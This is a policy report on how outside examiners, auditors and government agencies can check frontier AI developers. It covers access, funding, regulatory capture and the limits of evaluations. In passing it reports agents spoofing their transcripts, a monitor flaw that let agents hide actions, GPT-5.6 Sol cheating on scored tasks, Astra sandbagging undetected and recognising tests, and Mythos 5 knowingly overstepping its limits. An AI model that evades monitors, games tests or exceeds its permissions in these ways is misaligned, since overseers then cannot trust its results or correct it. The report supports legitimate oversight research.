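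The investigators had far too little time to read all of the more than 70,000 messages the agents had exchanged. At ten seconds each, that would take about 194 hours, while three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144. The team therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed, so an auditor should compare an agent's transcript with a record the agent can't edit, such as a separate log of network traffic.

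METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it, so readers can see where evidence is missing. OpenAI's choice of dates probably limited the investigation more than its redactions did, because it left out the warnings of May and June. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, wanted the law to require, for serious incidents, the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash.

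From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but the evaluators have not verified this.

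Anthropic had allowed a similar exercise earlier in the year. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Both companies had presumably looked for such flaws themselves, so giving a small outside team internal access seems well worth the effort.

### IVOs, government testers and embedded evaluators

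An outside examiner can be a private auditor or IVO, a government tester, or an embedded evaluator. The table compares the IVOs in the July text of the FRONTIER Act with current arrangements for the other examiners.

| | IVO | Government tester | Embedded evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | The developer, presumably, since it must retain the IVO | Taxpayers | Anthropic pays its first evaluator; some others take no money from developers |
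| Who chooses | The developer, from a list of licensed organisations | The government | The developer, which may also approve individual staff |
| Security clearances | No stated requirement | Staff can hold them | Companies do their own screening |
| Continuity | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months | Mostly around releases | Six weeks to four months in OpenAI's pilots with published lengths |
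| Power to publish | Reports go to government and the developer | Depends on the government of the day | The evaluator writes the report; the developer can usually redact it |

In principle, IVOs would have the best access. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, they could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. But the developer would choose its own IVO. If four licensed IVOs were strict and a fifth was lenient, a developer that wanted an easy review would hire the fifth. Random assignment would give it only a one-in-five chance of getting the lenient one. The bill would instead have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on how independent the IVOs are, which might expose a problem but would leave Congress to fix it.

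Government testers don't depend on developers for revenue, and they can work with classified information, which matters most for checking claims about weapons. If a developer claims that its model can't help design a nuclear device, a private auditor without a clearance may not be allowed to know which of the model's answers are correct. But AISI's experience with GPT-5.5 suggests that government testers aren't guaranteed access to the version that matters, and CAISI's successor can't publish freely.

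An embedded evaluator is the most likely to notice something that no report mentions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security, and model alignment (whether models do what their developers intend). But an evaluator who works with the engineers every day may come to share their views. Rotating evaluators would help, though they would know less about the company.

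Financial ties can undermine an evaluator's independence in any of these arrangements. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

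Donations are one alternative to funding from developers. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to turn down developers' money. But donors may not support enough evaluators for every developer, year after year. Another option is to charge developers a levy and have an agency assign the examiners, so that developers fund the work but don't choose who examines them. The examiners could still work on site, as embedded evaluators do now.

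### What came of the September promises

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Altman promised "employee-like access".

In negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. Faculty was the first evaluator Anthropic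 had named, and the details of its access and reporting were still unsettled. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

By then OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the remaining staff have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

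On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control during training, evaluation or internal use. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire will study the internal activity of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings.

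ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems among the resources that assessors may receive, depending on the task. That is much more than outsiders usually get, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says openly that it is well short of an employee's access. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read those models' raw written reasoning. They can ask OpenAI for more access, and Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

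Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, the ones the public knows least about. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the published terms don't provide for a copy to government. So if Transluce finds that an internal model is deceptive, the agency may not find out.

The limits on talking to staff could matter even more. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The employee would therefore have to share any bad news in front of OpenAI. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can tell readers when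 OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This is a serious omission because compliance is the main thing outsiders can't learn about by testing models.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That is reasonable for a first attempt, and Transluce already expects a broader follow-up in early 2027. But Altman's September promise of employee-like access did not mention a trial period, and the pilots, while better than nothing, have not yet fulfilled it.

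### Examining secrets safely

Developers have good reason to protect their weights and training methods, but an examiner can inspect a great deal without removing anything. METR and Redwood researchers tested OpenAI's monitoring system on the company's premises, with an escort, using company devices that never left the building. A stricter arrangement is a secure room where the computers have no outside connection and visitors leave their phones outside.

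A restricted interface gives the developer even more protection. The examiner writes a test, the developer's servers run it, and only the answers come back. This works well for questions the examiner can plan in advance, such as how often a model succeeds across 200 tasks, but poorly for an investigation, where each answer suggests a new question that may need permission. The examiner also needs proof that the servers ran the right model, which a hash of the weights could help provide.

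The financial cost is modest. Apollo's pilot takes 24 person-months. If each month cost $30,000, including overheads, the total would be $720,000. That is less than 0.1% of the $1 billion a company must spend over three years to count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. The more serious drawback is the effect on the quality of the work. An examiner in a secure room can't easily consult a colleague elsewhere or use familiar software. If a company escort sits in on interviews, staff will probably say less. A company that can see what an examiner searches for on its devices will know what the examiner suspects.

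Some protections would also require more evaluators, who are already scarce. Reuters reports that companies have discussed barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at the same time. Under that rule, covering the five leading American developers with teams of six would take 30 people, and no evaluator could compare two companies from the inside. A waiting period between assignments would also protect secrets, but it would worsen the shortage.

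### Security and delay

Developers mainly object that outsiders could leak secrets to rivals or give thieves a way to steal them. This concern is plausible, since an evaluator that held several developers' secrets would be an obvious target. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

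Having examiners work on-site addresses much of this objection, because the secrets stay on the developer's machines. Developers already trust many employees with the same code and messages, and any of them could leave for a competitor, so a few vetted examiners add little to the risk. The objection is stronger against sending copies of the weights to an outside office, but examiners can check most claims without such copies.

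Developers would also like to decide when outsiders come in and how much they see. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes choosing the timing and depth of an assessment according to the model, its use and the assessor's qualifications. Some flexibility is sensible, because someone checking how a product handles dangerous requests doesn't need to read all of the company's messages. But a developer with something to hide could use that flexibility to keep examiners away from it. The risk of lawsuits makes this more tempting. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

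The other objection is that assessments would delay releases. If a developer updates its model every few weeks, a six-week assessment before each update would be unworkable. GovAI proposes continuous assessments instead, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. An examiner who has watched the training already knows the model by the release date. Some checks are also quick. AISI's experts needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, so a few days with the final version would have given them a fair chance to test the repair.

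Delay can also make a review less useful to the public. METR and Redwood finished testing OpenAI's monitoring system on 11 August, but their summary didn't appear until 22 October, 72 days later. The summary described the system as of 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the testing. An agency would want the findings as soon as the examiners had them, even if the public version took longer.

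## What would stay unknown even with full access?

An examiner with full access could learn everything the developer knows about a model, but some important questions would stay open because the developer can't answer them either. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it had found that the model was much better than earlier ones at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful as evidence. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public account of its safety tests, OpenAI was still investigating the cause. A disclosure law could have made OpenAI report the problem sooner, but OpenAI could not have disclosed a cause it hadn't found.

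Disclosure and access can only pass on what somebody already knows. Learning more takes research, some of which also requires access. METR (2026) wrote in its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that an ordinary pre-release test cannot show whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because checking this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### What a failed test leaves open

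Even with full access, a failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks a skill, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. The model may also have deliberately underperformed. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so in ways that monitors built to catch this did not detect.

Small changes to a test can greatly affect the result. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment and counted how often it attacked software projects outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) after an edit ruled it out more explicitly. Somebody who had run only the second version might have thought the behaviour was very rare.

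In one test, OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut next to very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But the test used only two planted services, and six days after publishing its system card, OpenAI added a warning that a rate of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

An agency can at least ask whether the testers stopped too early. If a model's score on a dangerous skill rises from 20% to 28% to 35% with each doubling of the testers' effort, they have probably not found the model's limit. Scores of 35%, 36% and 36% would be more reassuring, though a different method could still raise them.

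### Why one model got three very different scores

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, which METR records or estimates for a set of tasks, mostly in software. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running. A model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in a few minutes.

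To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and b equal to 1, the model would complete about 92% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

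The method needs some tasks that the model usually fails, because without them the data don't constrain the far end of the curve. Such tasks are running short. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite would take a person eight hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and that METR's best estimate for it was 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. The human times are also unreliable, since many of those for long tasks are guesses, as METR's Ajeya Cotra admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

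Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol created another problem, because the estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

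| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given; far outside the suite's reliable range |

Suppose, for example, that a suite has ten tasks that each take a person about 30 hours, and a model solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the examiner drops those five tasks. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate drops to half, so the first rate puts it below 30 hours and the other two put it above. If the suite has no tasks long enough to show where that drop happens, the horizon has to be extrapolated. The top of METR's middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than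 five years of full-time work.

None of the three ways of scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting every case as a failure can understate the model's skill, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting every case as a success credits it for work it did not do. METR called none of the results robust. It had already seen the model's raw reasoning and tested a version without guardrails, so more disclosure would not have settled the matter, though tasks better protected against cheating might have.

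From other test scores and the long-term trend, METR still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals and would not enable fully automated AI research. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement by experienced people, and applying a legal limit of, say, 50 hours would have required a number.

The measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on its own staff's work, estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a horizon of roughly three hours or less, far below METR's estimate of 12 hours for a model released in February. METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while a real research task may depend on unfamiliar code or a colleague's unfinished experiment. If a legal threshold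 were set at ten hours, the same company could be above it on one measure and below it on the other.

Equal steps on METR's scale are not equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks with 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Under a rule requiring a new review at every doubling, the amount of progress between reviews would therefore vary widely.

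METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and it published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A program can't mark this kind of work, so people have to. That is slow, and they may disagree about what is useful.

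### When a model recognises a test

A test is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Developers look for this by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested or graded. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 model expressed awareness of being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. Apollo Research, testing Astra for OpenAI, found such remarks in 41% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Astra behaved well in most of those runs, but Apollo concluded that the good behaviour was not substantial evidence either way, because of this awareness and because testing lasted only three days.

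More realistic tests help. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra redo the last step in a simulation. Astra's actions set off 34 serious alarms, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious alarms. This is fairly good evidence of improvement, but OpenAI could exclude only the cases where a model had expressed this awareness in writing. Anthropic says such awareness in its own Mythos 5 is significant and "not always verbalized".

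It is also unclear how a model's suspicion that it is in a simulation affects its behavior. Astra often considered that the UK institute's hacking exercises might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they are fake, the results are weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. The institute was still running experiments to find out which of these patterns fits Astra.

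Written reasoning has been the best available way to study a model's motives, but it is getting less reliable. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to write down incriminating thoughts and can do much more without writing anything. Telling Astra that a monitor reads its reasoning could be enough to make it write much less. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring. They show what Astra can do, but not that it does this on its own.

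This makes good results hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured in June that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to hide them. Astra, released ten weeks later, had far fewer visible faults. OpenAI's changes to its training are a plausible reason, but better concealment would produce some of the same results. An agency with all of OpenAI's records would still have to consider both explanations.

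### What examiners can learn from inside the model

Behaviour and written reasoning can mislead, so researchers can also look at the model's internal activity. One common method is a probe. Researchers record the activity while the model handles labelled examples, such as tests and ordinary work, then fit a simple formula that separates the two groups and apply it to new cases. They can also suppress the pattern of activity that the formula picks out and see whether the model behaves differently. If it behaves worse, some of its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test.

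These methods already produce useful findings. Anthropic says Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that it was overstepping. Someone who saw only the model's actions could not have distinguished this from an honest mistake.

But a probe finds only the pattern that researchers trained it to find. Nobody can yet read a frontier model's weights and list its goals or skills, so no current method can certify that a model has no hidden aim. Researchers also lack good examples of models deceiving people without instructions, which is what they most want to detect. They can instruct a model to lie and record the resulting pattern, but uninstructed deception might produce a different one.

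Rare behaviour is also hard to identify reliably. Suppose 100 runs in a million involve serious deception, and a probe catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest runs. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms along with the 90 real ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. The probe would still be valuable for choosing which runs a person should read, but its results would not justify a certificate of safety or an accusation.

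When OpenAI released Astra, it was still only investigating monitoring based on a model's internal activity. People who want compulsory audits worry that "it's getting harder to understand why [AI models are] doing what they're doing," as Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

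### Two honest examiners, one set of records

Anthropic has set a threshold at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have much stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time it reaches that threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached it. It then gave METR 11 weeks of access to its internal data and staff.

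METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR also judged that Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Cotra, who had read her colleagues' report, said Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its line (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

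This difference comes partly from dates, since Anthropic was describing August and METR October, and partly from definitions. METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to AI. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra year, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier rate, just below the threshold. Counting the whole speed-up gives 2. A range of 1.3 to 3 is also consistent with either conclusion.

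Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, so the public can't check the estimate. Fuller disclosure would let them check it, but the estimate would still be a range, because METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret the evidence even after seeing it unredacted.

A legal standard of "acceptable" catastrophic risk would produce the same kind of dispute with more at stake. Suppose a model shows no sabotage in 1,000 tests but suspects it is being tested in half of them. One examiner counts every test and is 95% confident that the true sabotage rate is below 0.3%. Another discards the suspicious half, which raises that upper bound to 0.6%. A third thinks the model may have had suspicions it never wrote down, and concludes that the tests provide very little evidence about how it behaves in real use.

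The examiners would then have to turn these views into a chance of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act's test for independent verification organizations weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. If the examiners agree that the benefits are worth $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $50 billion, the model passes when the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. An examiner who puts the chance at 0.5% expects a loss of $250 million and approves the model, while one who puts it at 5% expects a loss of $2.5 billion and refuses. They have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the right figure.

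Congress could reduce disagreement by specifying what evidence a developer must produce and what happens when that evidence is inconclusive. The rule for inconclusive evidence matters more, because a wide range of risk estimates counts against release if the developer must show that the risk is acceptable, but in favour of release if the agency must show that it is unacceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, so the burden of proof could decide most cases involving these two dangers.

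### How far the comparison with medicines and aircraft goes

Regulators approve medicines and aircraft without certainty. Anthropic drew on this in June when it proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with government able to block or reverse a release. Medicine and aircraft regulators rely mainly on margins, staged approval and conditions.

Safety margins work best where engineers can measure the danger. An airliner's structure must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and engineers can check this by bending a wing until it breaks. For AI, there is often no agreed measure of danger to which a margin could be applied. An agency can still be cautious about safeguards, as OpenAI was when it tightened its controls on Astra after determining that the model *might* reach the company's highest level of hacking skill. A law could require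 this whenever tests can't rule out a dangerous ability. But with measurements as uncertain as METR's, the rule would cover nearly every frontier model, including some that deserve lighter treatment.

Staged approval carries over better to AI. For decades, most twin-engine airliners had to stay within about an hour of an airport. From 1985, the FAA let some fly up to two hours away, and later three, as the engines built up a record of reliability. A model could likewise start with a few staff users and narrow permissions, then get more of both. OpenAI restricted internal use of Astra for a while before making it more widely available.

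The record builds up less dependably for AI, though. An engine type stays much the same for years, while a model may change every few weeks. Patients in a drug trial react more or less independently, so if 3,000 take a drug without a particular side effect, the regulator can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than one in 1,000. Copies of one model share the same flaws and can influence each other, as they did when about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Running 3,000 agents without incident is therefore weaker evidence of safety than treating 3,000 patients without the side effect.

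Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect a laboratory test and cut their emissions until it ended. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and Europe later made road tests part of approval. The equivalent for AI is monitoring real use, which OpenAI has attempted by replaying coding tasks. The replays can still be distinguished from real tasks to some extent. When an AI judge had to pick the genuine version from a pair, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect copy. Investigators could also find Volkswagen's deceptive software because engineers had written it. If a model learns in training to behave differently when tested, there may be no such file to find and no engineer who knows about the behaviour.

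Conditions are probably the most useful of the three. An agency could approve a model for specific uses, cap the number of agents, and let the approval expire after six months unless new evidence supports it. It could also withdraw approval after a specified kind of failure, as regulators do when a drug turns out to harm people. Such conditions suit models that run on the developer's own servers but are useless once the weights are published.

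Drug regulators can also learn from harm in a few patients, and aviation became safer partly because investigators studied crashes. An agency can't sensibly wait for AI catastrophes to learn from. It would have to learn from near misses instead, and decide how far to presume that a model with no near misses is safe.

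## Could a federal agency handle the information, and may it demand it?

The federal government currently lacks the money and staff to carry out most of the monitoring that Congress is considering. The law is less of an obstacle, since Congress could probably make developers hand over most of what an agency would want to know. Publishing that information, or searching a company's offices without a warrant, would be harder to defend. Congress has never passed a law of this kind, so no court has ruled on one.

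### What the testing centre can afford

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, gets $10 million a year. Embedding six evaluators at each of the five leading American developers, at a hypothetical $30,000 per person per month, would cost $10.8 million a year, leaving no money for chips to run tests on or staff to read the reports.

The British institute has about eight times as much money as CAISI, according to the Associated Press, and more than 100 technical staff by its own count. If each CAISI employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the centre's budget would pay for 40 people.

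Federal rules generally cap the salaries of career specialists at just under $200,000 a year, while experienced researchers at the leading developers can earn several times that, largely in shares. Some people will accept less for public service, and the British institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But CAISSI has been an unstable place to work. The Hindustan Times article reports that in April 2026 the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. His replacement left after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also acting director.

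Congress has considered giving the centre much more. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and given the centre a formal basis in law. It would also have let the centre pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The five embedded teams would take about 11% of a $100 million budget. Congress would still have had to approve the money each year, because authorising spending does not provide it.

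The FRONTIER Act dropped all of this. The July text creates its new regulator, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in a single line of the definitions. It gives the office no budget, no special hiring powers and very little power to charge fees, and does not mention the existing testing centre. Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to finish three sets of rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A 60-day public comment period would leave 120 days to hire lawyers and engineers, write the rules and answer the comments.

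Trahan's November revision would replace the single line with an Office of AI Security inside Commerce. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it was not yet clear whether the office would get the money and salaries that the July bill left out. A separate House Science Committee amendment (2026) to H.R. 9363 would at least require the Commerce Secretary to appoint a qualified director for the centre within three months.

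In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that Congress should start building expertise now, because an agency can't acquire it in days or even months, and AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within two years. He doubts that Commerce would make this a priority, since its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. But he argues that even a weak office with good legal powers would be useful if the politics changed later.

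Money would not solve every problem immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation relies on test methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet and would take years to develop. Even simple agents are hard to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. Catching such mistakes requires examining every step, which takes much more time.

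Private testers could do some of this work, but Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reported. A new agency would do better to start with incident reports and short factual forms, which need few specialists, and add technical thresholds once it had staff who could check them.

### Pressure from industry and from the White House

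An agency with enough staff can still come to protect the companies it supervises, which economists call regulatory capture. Frontier AI has several of the usual conditions for it. Developers hold the information and employ most of the experts, and an examiner may hope to work for one of them later.

How an agency is funded matters too. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former bank regulator, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. Banks could also switch regulators by changing their type of charter. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office.

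If five AI developers shared an agency's costs equally, each would provide 20% of its funding. Depending on developers for money is less dangerous if the law fixes the fee and no developer can choose a different regulator. For example, if five developers each spent $10 billion a year on AI, a 0.2% levy on that spending would raise $100 million, as much as the June draft authorised.

Commerce has already faced questions about its dealings with a powerful company. Its agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, the data centre company in Singapore, had smuggled chips. After lawyers for Nvidia, Megaspeed's supplier, contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Investigators may hand a case to prosecutors because they take it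 seriously, so this is weak evidence of regulatory capture, but an AI regulator should have to record contact of this kind.

Politicians can also capture an agency. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official explained the move by saying that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

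The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

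Some people think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. The arrangement's informality seems worst, because outsiders could not tell who had asked for a change or why.

Political control is especially risky when an agency knows every developer's weaknesses. A president could use a real but minor flaw to delay a critic's model while ignoring a worse flaw in an ally's. The Hindustan Times article reported that some officials believed the April dismissal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. Their belief is not proof, but a company in Anthropic's position might hesitate to volunteer bad news.

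Congress used to protect some regulators by letting the president dismiss them only for good cause. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), issued on 29 June, largely ended this protection. Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission because their service did not fit his priorities. Six justices upheld the dismissals and overruled a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) recounts that courts had at first read that precedent broadly to protect members of other boards.

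The majority reasoned that the commission exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them. A federal AI regulator would do the same things, so the president could almost certainly fire its head at will, whatever term Congress set.

The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is different, and whether Congress may protect members of a body that uses no executive power from removal. A purely investigative AI board might argue that it is such a body. But Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent lists the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies whose protection is now in doubt, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). That board only investigates accidents and recommends improvements. Ordinary staff may be less secure too. The law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the opinion mentions no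 exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still support them.

Congress could still make interference harder to hide. It could require the agency to publish its findings by a fixed date, send unredacted copies to committees in both chambers, and record any change a political official makes to a technical conclusion. A president could dismiss the agency's head for following these rules but couldn't lawfully cancel the rules.

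### Lessons from nuclear plants, banks and Boeing

Three American industries already have continuing inspection, and each system has failed at least once.

| System | Access | Staffing | A failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resident inspectors at nuclear plants | Anywhere a regular employee can go, without notice | At least two per site by long practice, for up to seven years each | Davis-Besse, 2002: corrosion nearly opened a reactor vessel |
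| Examiners at large banks | All of the bank's records and staff | About 65 at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 | The "London Whale" trades, 2012: a loss of at least $6.2 billion |
| Manufacturers' employees who check aircraft for the government | Everything the manufacturer shows its own staff | About 1,500 at Boeing, under an office of about 45 officials | The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: 346 deaths |

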